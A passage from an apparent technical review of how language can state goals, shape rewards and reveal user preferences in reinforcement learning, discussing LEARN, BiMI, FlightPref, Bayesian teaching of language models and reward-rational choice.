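Goyal and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's predictions and the share of each action. For "climb down the ladder", the correlation was slightly positive for moving down (0.07) and strongly negative for the other common actions, at around −0.6, so the hint mostly worked by discouraging other actions. Three people described a route that went left, under some skulls and down a ladder. Two mentioned going down, and their descriptions sped up learning. The third left that out, writing "move to the left and go under the skulls", which made the network discourage moving down, and the agents learned no faster than without language.

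The task where hints slowed learning had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". For that sentence, the correlation was 0.51 for moving left, which isn't part of the description, and only 0.07 for a plain jump. The researchers found that LEARN generally had trouble with the word "jump". Players usually jump while moving left or right. The game treats jumping, jumping left and jumping right as separate actions, but people use the same word for all three.

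LEARN also ignores objects. Given "Jump over the skull while going to the left", it rewards jumping and moving left a lot, wherever the skull is. It also can't distinguish "jump, then climb down" from "climb down, then jump", because each action takes up the same share of the time in both. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this crude reading still helps because most objects in the game can only be used in one way. A ladder is for climbing, so an agent that moves up and down a lot will probably use one.

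They also tested how good the predictions had to be by adding random noise to the potential in one of the tasks. Hints still helped even with a lot of noise. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it doesn't consistently push the agent in a wrong direction the way the misreading of "jump" did.

### Letting the system see the screen

An obvious improvement is to give the network images from the game. Cao and colleagues did this with the same descriptions and 15 tasks, replacing the action shares with 15 frames from each clip, in order. Their agents completed about 1,760 episodes on average, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN. Again, around half of the gain seems to come from the ladder task.

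Oddly, Cao and colleagues' network was less accurate than LEARN at judging whether a sentence matched a clip (67% against about 82%). The figures may not be comparable, because LEARN's "unrelated" examples include random action frequencies, which are probably easy to spot, whereas Cao and colleagues took each wrong sentence from another part of the same recording.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They observed that LEARN succeeded only on separate short tasks and that the agent struggled with the full game. They then tested later systems that compare images with instructions in three games with rare rewards: Montezuma's Revenge; Minigrid, where the agent has to visit places in a given order; and Crafter, a survival game. One of these systems was Pixl2R, which Goyal and others developed after LEARN to judge the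 current frame. Higher scores below are better, but they can only be compared within a column.

| Source of extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Unfamiliar situations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language (Pixl2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Language, with a correction for noise | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Language, with the correction, plus unfamiliar situations | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

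In all three games, the agent did worse with uncorrected language rewards than with no extra reward. The matching was too generous, giving high scores to clips played backwards, to instructions with "do not" in front of them, and to tasks the agent had done in the wrong order or only half finished. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues built two artificial judges to find out which kind of error matters more. One failed to reward some correct steps, and the other rewarded all of them but also gave a small one-off reward in places where it shouldn't have. Undeserved rewards did more damage than missing ones, as they do with judges of finished tasks.

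Their correction, called BiMI, rewards the agent at most once per instruction, and only if the match is very close. The reward is smaller for instructions that appear fulfilled more often, falling from 0.7 for an instruction that appears fulfilled in 30% of steps to 0.1 for one that appears fulfilled in 90%. This helped a lot in Minigrid. But Montezuma's Revenge was the only game in which adding the corrected language reward to the bonus for unfamiliar situations clearly helped. In Crafter, the agent still did better without language.

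### The same judge, used in two ways

The earlier methods that Huang and colleagues criticise reward the agent whenever the match passes a threshold, up to a cap. They never subtract this reward later, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Müller and Kudenko tested how much this matters by using the same source of hints for both kinds of reward.

VLM-PBRS needs a short description of the goal. During training, a small vision-language model compares pairs of images from the agent's own attempts and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network is trained to score single images so that the preferred one in each pair tends to score higher. This score, mapped to the range 0 to 0.9, becomes the potential. The upper limit is below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the step into the goal always earns a positive net reward.

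The vision-language models were often wrong when comparing images. On the seven simulated robot tasks, their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. One model picked the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of what the images showed.

Even so, the agents learned faster than with the sparse reward alone in all five tasks where the judgements were better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned scores directly to the reward, as an earlier method does, the agents improved in two of these tasks but had trouble learning good policies in the other three. In the two tasks where the judgements were no better than chance, the potentials still helped slightly. The researchers also replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set. When every judgement was wrong, the agents learned more slowly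 at first than agents without hints, but they still learned the task and ended up ahead, perhaps because the bonuses made them explore more.

This is the best evidence for using words only as hints. The judge was unreliable in both cases, and the outcome depended on whether the agent could keep rewards it had been given by mistake. The tests were small, with five training runs per method in the main comparison, and all were in simulation.

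### Recent systems that bend the rule

Other recent systems start from a potential but add something that doesn't cancel. Reward-Zero, which Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, built on CLIP, is one of them. Its potential rises as the camera image comes to match a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and falls the more the image resembles the start of the attempt:

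Φ = 0.7 × (match with the goal sentence) − 0.3 × (match with the first image)

Zhang and colleagues checked this on frames from successful attempts at five simulated tasks. The potential rose from one stage to the next, as it should, in 13 of 18 cases. Small objects were a problem. In one task, the peg was about seven pixels long in the image CLIP received, too small for CLIP to track it into the hole.

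Reward-Zero also gives a completion bonus at every step, which grows as the potential approaches a set threshold. With the weight the paper suggests, a robot gets 0.25 for each step it stays at the threshold. Nothing cancels these bonuses, so the robot could in principle get more reward by staying there than by finishing. In the experiments, a four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster and more reliably with Reward-Zero than without it. But the robot was also receiving a hand-made reward for progress, so the result is little evidence of how Reward-Zero would do on tasks where the only other reward comes at the end.

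Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the cancellation in *World Potential Model*. They train language models to do household tasks and science experiments in simulated worlds. For each task, they list milestones based on one successful example, and a second language model judges which milestone the agent has reached. This judgment determines the potential, which ranges from 0 to 1.

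If the bonuses cancelled, two attempts with the same start and the same outcome would get almost the same total, even if one went smoothly and the other wandered about. Zhao and colleagues want to tell these apart, so they discount later bonuses by an additional factor ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the agent that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and back still gains 0.394 on the way up, but the loss of 0.402 now counts for only 0.199. The agent therefore earns a net bonus of 0.195 for going back and forth, which the cancelling was meant to prevent. Agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents rewarded only for the final outcome, by between 3 and 8 percentage points in all six comparisons. Zhao and colleagues didn't report a version with ρ = 1, which would have shown whether giving up the guarantee was worth it.

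A system can also lose the guarantee by accident. Hounwanou and colleagues describe a system in which a language model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one. They present a proof that even very wrong scores can't change the best policy. But in their formula, the step that completes a subgoal ends with a score for the old subgoal, and the next step begins with a score for the new one, so the two scores don't cancel. If the model gives the finished subgoal a 1 and the next one a 0, the agent keeps almost the whole point, much as Kaplan's agent kept its reward for each completed instruction. The scores would cancel if the step that completes a subgoal ended with the score for the new one. Hounwanou and colleagues switched the bonuses off in their own training run because scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their computer,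 so the run couldn't have revealed the problem.

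## Words as evidence of preferences, as in choosing a flight

A block-building instruction or a hint about a skull concerns one task, but a booking agent serves the same person repeatedly. If that person has to explain what they want before every trip, the agent saves them little effort. A good human assistant learns from the first few requests and then books without help. Preference learning aims to give an agent the same ability.

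The agent could watch which flights the person takes, but a single choice fits many preferences. It could ask for a full list of preferences, but few people could say how many dollars a non-stop flight is worth to them. The strongest argument for learning from ordinary requests is that people already have to make them to get a flight, and what they say often shows why they want it.

### What else the speaker could have said

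In the earlier example, the menu has one expensive JetBlue flight and two cheap flights on other airlines. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and "I'd like the expensive flight" refer to the same flight, so a system that only has to make today's booking can treat them as equivalent. Lin and colleagues argue that the difference matters for later trips. People tend to mention what they care about, especially if they expect the listener to choose for them again. Someone who says "JetBlue" therefore probably likes JetBlue, but their attitude to the price is still unclear.

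Earlier methods lost this evidence. They first translated the sentence into an action, such as booking the first flight on the list, and then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from that action, without considering the user's wording.

However, the user may have said "JetBlue" only because it was a handy label for the flight, not because they prefer the airline. A good model has to allow for both explanations.

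### A speaker with two aims

Lin and colleagues assume that a speaker wants to get the right flight now and also wants to describe their preferences, so that the listener can choose well later. The probability that someone with preference weights θ says the utterance u is a mixture of the two aims:

P(u | θ, menu) = α × P_action(u | θ, menu) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is the probability that a speaker who cares only about today's flight would say u. This speaker finds the highest-scoring flight on the menu and uses words that would lead a listener to it. P_reward is the probability that a speaker who is only describing their preferences would say u, so it doesn't depend on the menu. The weight on P_action is α, a number between 0 and 1 that Lin and colleagues call the speaker's "nearsightedness".

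The listener works backwards from the utterance to the preferences with Bayes' rule. An explanation's probability after the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true:

P(θ | u, menu) ∝ P(u | θ, menu) × P(θ)

The result replaces P(θ) when the next utterance arrives. This is a pragmatic listener like the one in SHRDLURN, except that it infers lasting preferences instead of one arrangement of blocks.

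Suppose the user likes either JetBlue or expensive flights, with equal odds, and has only the two phrases to choose from. Both kinds of user want the same flight on this menu, and each phrase is equally likely as a way to refer to it, so P_action is 0.5 in both cases. As a description, "JetBlue" has a probability of 0.9 from someone who likes JetBlue and 0.1 from someone who likes expensive flights. With α = 0.5, the probability of hearing "the JetBlue flight" is:

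- from a user who likes JetBlue: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- from a user who likes expensive flights: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

The odds started even, so they are now 70 to 30 in favour of JetBlue. A listener that learns from the action alone (α = 1) stays at 50 to 50. One that treats every sentence as a pure description (α = 0) reaches 90 to 10, which is too confident if the user was just pointing at a flight.

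Suppose the next menu has a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta flight, and the user again says "the JetBlue flight". Someone who likes expensive flights would want the Delta flight, so their P_action for this phrase is 0. For someone who likes JetBlue it is 1, because "the expensive flight" would get them the Delta flight. The two probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the odds rise to about 98 to 2. Even the listener that learned nothing from the first sentence would now be certain, because only one kind of user would choose this flight. Choices are good evidence when the menu separates the possible reasons for them, but the agent doesn't control which flights are on the menu.

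### The FlightPref game

To test the model on real language, Lin and colleagues built FlightPref, a game in which one paid online worker played a customer and another played an assistant. The customer received a preference weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of eight features, giving 5⁸, or 390,625, possible combinations. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which reuses the customers' descriptions, lists the features as four airlines, price, number of stops, longest stop and how long before a meeting the flight arrives.

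Both players saw a menu of three flights, and the customer typed which one they wanted. On each later menu, the assistant could either guess or ask for another description. A right guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100, and asking lost 20. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful on the next menu.

The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some utterances applied only to the current menu, such as "i like the flight that is $64". Others expressed a general preference, such as "anything but american". Many combined the two, such as "one stop that is short".

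Lin and colleagues tested their model on the 91 games in which the pairs had scored highest. After each utterance, the model updated its probabilities and averaged over the possible weights to get a single estimate. They then generated 1,000 new menus and counted how often the estimated weights led to the same choice of flight as the true ones. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

| What the listener learns from | Accuracy on unseen menus |
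|---|---|
| The action alone (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| The description alone (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever of the first two does better in each round | 62.9% |

A listener that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five would score 60.2%, so the full model learned almost that much from a handful of short messages.

The full model scored 6.3 points higher than the one that used only actions, which supports the main claim that the wording contains evidence the chosen flight doesn't. Adding actions to descriptions produced a statistically significant but much smaller gain of 1.3 points.

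That comparison somewhat understates how much actions help, because the customers never clicked on a flight. The model had to infer each choice from the customer's words, and it was right only 74% of the time. When the researchers skipped the updates where it had picked the wrong flight, the full model's lead over descriptions alone after six utterances grew from two points to six. A real booking site would usually know which flight the customer took.

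The researchers also tested more directly whether it matters what else the speaker could have said. They tried two versions that inferred preferences directly from the words, without working out how likely a speaker with those preferences would be to choose these words over others. These versions scored 53.6% and 52.7%, losing most of the benefit of the words.

### Why words help early and choices help later

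Using words as well as actions helped the full model most, compared with using actions alone, when it had seen only a few utterances. Lin and colleagues noticed that people tend to mention the features with the most extreme weights, which also matter most in determining which flight is best. A single choice is much harder to interpret because the three flights differ in many ways.

But people repeat themselves, and a customer who says for the third time that they dislike American Airlines adds little information. Each new choice involves different prices, times and stops, so it also provides evidence about features the customer never mentions. The full model's advantage over descriptions alone therefore tended to grow with the number of utterances, although it was statistically significant only after five or more.

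Choices also show how people trade one feature against another. Suppose a traveller picks JetBlue when it costs $100 more than an otherwise identical Delta flight, but picks Delta when JetBlue costs $300 more. The most they would pay to fly JetBlue instead of Delta is between $100 and $300 extra. Hardly anyone would mention that amount in a request, and many people couldn't state it if asked.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, found the same pattern in a very different task. A person and a robot assistant move through a maze of locked doors to fetch one of four coloured gems, and an observer must infer which gem they want. In one example, the person can reach the green gem alone but asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The request doesn't mention a gem, but someone who wanted the green gem would have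 no reason to ask, and someone who wanted the red gem would have asked for the red door, so the blue and yellow gems become the most likely goals.

Their model uses GPT-3 to estimate how likely the instruction would be under a plan for each gem, and a planning algorithm to do the same for each movement. It gave the true goal these average probabilities:

| | Before any movement | Halfway | At the end |
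|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Movements only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction improved the model's guesses most at the start, and the movements alone eventually led to guesses about as good. The model's guesses were also close to those of people who watched the same scenes (a correlation of about 0.96). The evidence comes from only 20 scenes, and the researchers wrote the instructions themselves.

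### Telling a label from a preference

The score of 62.9% in the FlightPref table comes from an oracle, a hypothetical listener that checks the answers of the action-only and description-only models against the true weights in each round and keeps the better one. It beats the full model because utterances differ so much in which of the two models interprets them better. One customer wrote "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" and went on to describe several other preferences. After that message, the description-only model was 52 percentage points more accurate than the action-only one. After "the cheaper the better", the action-only model was ahead by 37 points. That message states a general preference about price alone, while the flight it picks out also gives evidence about the airline, the stops and the arrival time.

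The full model used α = 0.5 for every utterance, so it couldn't adapt to these differences. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the balance to the utterance or to what the agent knows about the user. How much this would help is unclear, because some of the oracle's advantage must come from hindsight that no real listener could have. The words alone can also be ambiguous. Someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may love JetBlue, or may just be making clear which of two cheap flights they mean.

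### What the game left out

The researchers assigned the preferences at random and told the customers to pretend they held them. This allows exact scoring of the listener, but it probably makes the words more informative than usual. A customer with a list of weights on the screen can read out the largest ones, whereas a real traveller may never have thought about whether they would rather have a short stop or an early arrival. Testing on the best-scoring games also favours people who communicate well.

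The rewards were linear (a weighted sum of the features), so they couldn't represent a preference like "I'll take JetBlue, but only if it's non-stop". Each decision was also a single step.

A preference expressed in words can also guide a long series of decisions. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to search a house for an object, which can take up to 500 steps. During training they varied how much the reward depended on speed, thorough exploration and safety, so that one policy could follow any mixture. ChatGPT then turned a user's instruction into weights, and the robot changed its behaviour without further training. If a child has just fallen asleep, suitable weights might be 0 for speed, 0.3 for exploration and 0.7 for safety, whereas a user in a hurry might need 1, 0 and 0. The rewards were still linear, though, and having users compare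 examples of the robot's behaviour worked better than using language.

### People with preferences of their own

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), the best-known follow-up to FlightPref, tested whether language models can learn a user's preferences from choices alone, without any words from the user. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user wanted. Each flight has four features, and there are 624 possible simulated users.

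For comparison, the researchers built a Bayesian Assistant, which applies Bayes' rule exactly. Its accuracy on new menus rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. The eight language models ended between 37% and 58%, and most hardly improved after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds instead of five didn't help much. People who took the assistant's role reached 47%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

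The researchers then trained three of the smaller models on example conversations containing either the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations or only correct answers. Although the Bayesian Assistant was often wrong in the early rounds, models trained on its recommendations reached 68% to 76%, compared with 53% to 62% for those trained on correct answers. This is probably because its recommendations show the model what to conclude from the evidence it has, while the correct answer in round one depends on preferences the model can't know yet. The training also improved recommendations for hotels and for products in a simulated web shop.

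Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to use their own preferences, which Lin and colleagues had suggested as a next step. Each person stated how they felt about each feature and then chose from five menus. The Bayesian Assistant and the models trained on its recommendations did much worse than they had with simulated users, because people's choices often didn't fit what they had said they wanted. This is a problem for any method that treats words as evidence, since even a sincere statement can be a poor guide to what someone will choose. (These were answers to direct questions, though, and people may be more reliable when they ask for a particular flight.)

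The untrained language models did surprisingly well with real people from the start, but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Van Steenkiste and Linzen explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that such models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This is a good first guess about real people, but not about simulated users with random preferences.

A listener that interprets words can also use this kind of background knowledge. In the worked example, the two kinds of user were equally common. If instead only one user in ten liked expensive flights, the odds in favour of JetBlue would be 90 to 10 before the user said anything, and hearing "the JetBlue flight" would raise them to about 95 to 5. FlightPref couldn't test this because its random preferences made every list of weights equally likely.

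### Whether the model uses what it has learned

A model can recommend the right flights without a clear estimate of what the user wants. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, focusing on two versions of Gemma 2. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers agreed with it 69% of the time.

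In both versions, simple classifiers could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of the network, though more accurately in the first. To test whether the models relied on these estimates, the researchers overwrote part of the internal activity with a pattern for a different preference, such as a strong liking for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and not otherwise. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations passed 77% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case. The other model passed 52% of the time, close to chance.

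Finally, the researchers used ordinary arithmetic to calculate the best flight from the classifiers' estimates. This barely improved on the first model's own recommendations (86% agreement instead of 84%), but it raised the second model's agreement from 69% to 78%. The second model contained information about the user that it wasn't fully using. Designers who want to improve such an agent need to know whether it lacks information about the user or fails to use what it has, because collecting more evidence won't help much in the second case.

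### When to ask another question

An agent that is unsure can also ask. In FlightPref the human assistants could do this for 20 points, but Lin and colleagues' model never had the option. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, added it. Their rule compares the result the agent expects if it acts now with the result it expects after hearing the answer:

value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result now

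The agent asks its most valuable question if the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking the user. Otherwise, it acts. For example, suppose a user is 70% likely to prefer JetBlue, and the options are a cheap JetBlue flight and an expensive Delta flight. If the right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, booking JetBlue now is worth 0.7 on average. A truthful answer to "Do you like JetBlue?" would guarantee the right booking, so the question is worth 0.3. Once the agent is 98% sure of the user's preference, the question is worth only 0.02, and the agent should probably stop asking.

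Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a flight task derived from FlightPref. In the flight task, the agent saw a user's five earlier choices and could ask questions before predicting the next one. Across all tasks, the rule did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives were tuned for each condition and the rule needed no tuning. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was very high. In a guessing game with the highest penalty, the rule scored −0.96 because the penalties outweighed what it gained from its questions, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0.

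The agent could only ask questions that the researchers supplied, each with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. If a person replied "yes, but not if it means changing in Chicago", the agent could not take the condition into account.

### Preferences that nobody listed in advance

Lin and colleagues' listener can only learn about the eight features the designers chose. Later systems use language models to interpret a wider range of remarks, but many still choose from a fixed set of possibilities. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a language model works out which features a spoken remark concerns and how their weights should change, and the system combines this with physical corrections to the robot's movements. The shopping assistant in *Where and What* (2026) treats what a customer says as evidence about which item in a scene they want. For each item, it uses a language model to simulate what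 a customer who wanted that item would do.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, replace the list of weights with a list of sentences that can grow during the conversation. Each sentence is a possible goal, such as "I want cocoa" or "I want noodles". When the user says "I'd like something sweet", the system prompts a language model to play a person with each goal and calculates how likely that person would be to say those words. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. The language model replaces Lin and colleagues' speaker model, so nobody has to collect thousands of example requests first.

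The list may not contain what the user wants. To detect this, the system includes an entry called "Unspecified", which stands for a person with no particular goal. Such a person is more likely to say "I'd like something refreshing" than someone who wants cocoa or noodles is. If the user says this, "Unspecified" has the highest probability, and the system prompts the language model to propose new goals.

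Ma and colleagues tested the method on grocery shopping and on household tasks in a robot simulator, with a language model playing the user. The method clearly did better than a version that kept the list of goals but used a language model to pick the most likely one. The more important comparison was with a version that had no list and acted on the full conversation. A language model judge preferred the new method for groceries, but human raters saw no significant difference in either setting.

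*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the system, which allows for several goals at once and lets them change as the user talks. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to "vanilla cake for 12" and then add "no dairy". To estimate probabilities, the system now repeatedly asks a language model which of two sets of goals is more likely, then ranks the sets by their share of wins. In each setting, including a new one in which the agent writes code, at least one variant of the method did as well as or better than the versions without explicit goals. The method also cost slightly more to run. Most of the evidence again came from simulated users and language-model judges, although human raters in a small check ranked the methods in much the same order.

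The researchers also tested the ranking by itself on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was guaranteed to be among 20 candidates, the tournament found it every time. Asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. The tournament's accuracy fell to 33%, no better than the other methods, when a language model had to come up with the candidates.

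FlightPref avoids this difficulty because the customer's true weights are always among the 390,625 lists that the listener considers. A real traveller may refuse to change planes at a certain airport, and the listener cannot infer that preference from any amount of evidence about airlines, prices and stops unless it is first added to the possibilities.

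## What each use asks the agent to learn

The features a designer chooses limit what a booking agent can learn about its user, and the block and game experiments have similar limits. AGILE's reward model, for example, receives only the current grid, so it can't base rewards on how the agent moved the blocks. These limits follow from what the designers wanted each system to learn.

| | Stating the goal (AGILE) | Guiding learning (LEARN) | Revealing preferences (FlightPref) |
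|---|---|---|---|
| What the system learns from language | To recognise states that satisfy an instruction | How well a description matches a stretch of behaviour | How much the user values each feature of an option |
| Training data | Instructions paired with examples of goal states, plus the agent's own attempts | Clips of people playing, paired with descriptions | Requests, each with its menu and the speaker's true preference weights |
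| Who or what decides what counts as success | The learned recogniser | The game's own reward | The user |
| What carries over to new situations | Recognition of the goal, even if the way to reach it changes | The link between words and actions, in other rooms of the game | The weights, on any menu with the same features |
| What a misreading costs | The agent learns the wrong task | The agent wastes training time | The agent keeps making bad choices until someone corrects it |

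The biggest practical difference between the uses may be the training data they need. People can describe a clip they are watching, and they can usually recognise a finished arrangement of blocks. But Lin and colleagues also needed the true preference weights behind each request. They had these only because they had assigned them, and nobody could supply them for real customers.

### One sentence, three robots

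Suppose someone tells a delivery robot, "Take the blue corridor to the red table." Two corridors lead there, a green one that takes 4 steps and a blue one that takes 6. The only reward is 1 for arriving, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward comes with the last step, so the green route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the blue one 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

A designer who treats the sentence as a goal might train a recogniser on pictures of the robot at the red table. The robot then takes the green corridor, because its value of 0.729 is higher than the blue corridor's 0.590. The recogniser classifies every picture correctly, but the pictures show only the end of the trip, so the words "blue corridor" have no effect.

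A designer who treats the sentence as a hint might set the potential to 0.5 inside the blue corridor and 0 everywhere else. Stepping into the blue corridor then earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which probably makes the robot try that route sooner. But each of the next four steps costs 0.05, and the step out of the corridor to the table costs 0.5. With discounting, the bonuses on the blue route add up to

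0.45 − 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) − 0.5 × 0.590 = 0

The green route has no bonuses, so once the robot has learned what both routes are worth, it takes the green one. If the starting point also had a potential, say 0.1, both totals would fall by 0.1 and the robot would still take the green route.

As before, this works only if the potential is zero on arrival. Grześ (2017) derives this condition in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

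A designer who treats the sentence as evidence of a preference might have the robot infer that the speaker dislikes the green corridor. If entering it carries a penalty of 0.2 at the first step, the green route is worth 0.729 − 0.2 = 0.529 and the robot takes the blue one. Any penalty greater than 0.139 would have the same effect. The robot can also apply the inferred dislike to other errands, where it will avoid the green corridor without being told. However, the penalty only lowers the value of the green route and doesn't forbid it. If the blue route took 8 steps, it would be worth only 0.478, and the robot would go through the green corridor.

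### When the recogniser receives the whole path

Goals, like preferences, can concern routes. A recogniser that receives the whole path can reject any trip that doesn't go through the blue corridor. The green route is then worth 0 and the blue one is still worth 0.590, so the robot obeys the sentence. The result therefore depends on what the learned function receives as well as on how the designer uses the sentence.

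Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately left the agent's actions out of AGILE's reward model because they expected knowledge of what an instruction requires to carry over better than knowledge of how to do it. Generative adversarial imitation learning, the method that inspired AGILE's reward model, scores each action together with the state in which the agent takes it. Leaving actions out is reasonable when the instruction is to build an L from blocks, but in the corridor sentence, the route is part of what the instruction requires.

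*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) proves a general version of the corridor result. It defines a goal as a list of facts that must be true at the end, and the best plan as the shortest one that makes them true. No such goal can make an avoidable detour part of the best plan, because skipping the detour gives a shorter plan with the same ending. A reward function can, but the one in the proof is zero everywhere, so it makes the detour optimal only by making every route optimal. A penalty for entering the green corridor is a more convincing example.

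People's own goals often include rules about how to reach them. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent games for a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. In one of the 98 games, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything there. The researchers translated each game by hand into a program that scores a whole sequence of states and actions, so each program is both a statement of the goal and a reward function. Half of the 126 kinds of expression they counted in the programs appeared only once. A designer who decides in advance which kinds of rule to allow will therefore probably leave out many that people use.

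### One formula for every kind of input

If a goal can cover the route and a preference can determine the destination, the three uses may be versions of the same thing. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the best-developed argument for this. It treats whatever a person does to influence a robot as a choice, and each choice as evidence about the reward the person wants the robot to pursue. To interpret a choice, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what behaviour each option stands for. For example, if a person switches the robot off when they could have done nothing and let it carry on, the robot should conclude that stopping was better than what it was about to do.

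The probability of a choice depends on the reward for the behaviour it stands for:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the behaviour that fits the choice)

The number β measures how reliably people pick the best option. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the reward from the person's choice. For a sentence, Jeon and colleagues usually treat every path that fits the words as equally likely.

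Suppose the person in the corridor example could have used any of three sentences, and β is 10. "Go to the red table" fits both routes, so its average reward is halfway between theirs. The formula gives these probabilities for two possible speakers:

| Sentence | Speaker who only wants the robot to arrive | Speaker who also dislikes the green corridor |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the red table" | 0.29 | 0.32 |
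| "Take the blue corridor to the red table" | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| "Take the green corridor to the red table" | 0.57 | 0.24 |

If both kinds of speaker were equally common, the robot could infer from the blue sentence that the speaker is about 75% likely to dislike the green corridor, so it would learn about a preference from what looks like a plain instruction.

The same reasoning applies to goals and hand-written rewards. A designer chooses a reward because it works in the situations they have tested, so the robot should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants, and trust it less in situations the designer didn't foresee. On this view, goal specification is a form of preference learning in which the robot is too confident that it has understood what the designer wants.

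The table also shows a weakness of the formula, which is that it leaves out the effort of saying more. It makes "Take the green corridor" the most likely sentence from someone who only wants the robot to arrive, although most people would just say "Go to the red table" and let the robot find the way. In the published reviews of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer similarly objected that the framework doesn't account for the effort of giving feedback. The reviews also include an objection to treating all matching paths as equally likely, since a request to "prefer to avoid water" makes some paths better than others without ruling any out. The reviewer who raised this also asked what the framework lets people do that they couldn't do before.

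A robot can compare different kinds of input and ask for the most useful one. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons between two behaviours became more informative later. According to NeurIPS's summary of the review discussion, the reviewers agreed after reading the researchers' reply that their framework helps in comparing kinds of feedback.

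Hints are harder to fit in. Suppose a game-playing agent is already certain where the goal is and what reaching it is worth. Bayes' rule can't change a certain belief, so the agent learns nothing about the reward from "jump over the skull". The hint can still help, because the speaker knows which route is safe. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant in which a choice stands for a single action, and its probability depends on the best return the agent can get after taking it. That return depends on the skulls and ladders as well as the reward, so a hint could count as evidence about the return. This agrees with Wiewiora's proof that potential-based bonuses work like initial estimates of the return. But the hint would then be evidence about how the world works, which is the best reason to think that guiding an agent differs in kind from telling it what to aim for.

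### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

A more basic objection to treating everything as evidence about reward is that some of what people want can't be written as a Markov reward, the usual form. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that fits them.

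Suppose someone tells the robot, "Go to the table and come back the same way," and doesn't mind whether it uses the blue corridor or the green one. The state is the robot's location and whether it is on the way out or back. Returning through the corridor it used on the way out must be worth more than returning through the other. But the robot is in the same state at the table whichever corridor it took, so no Markov reward can make the better return route depend on the route out.

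Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also generated random tasks in very small environments and used an algorithm to check whether each had a suitable reward. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had none, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random tasks may not closely resemble the ones people ask for, so these results don't show how often the problem would occur in practice.

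The theorem is less of a problem for Jeon and colleagues than it first appears, because they define the reward on whole paths, so it can be 1 for any round trip that uses a single corridor and 0 for any other. Another solution is to record in the state which corridor the agent took on the way out, much as LEARN adds a count of past actions. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, so Abel and colleagues doubt that agents could learn rewards that depend on the whole history. The theorem therefore limits any system that gives rewards step by step, however it uses language.

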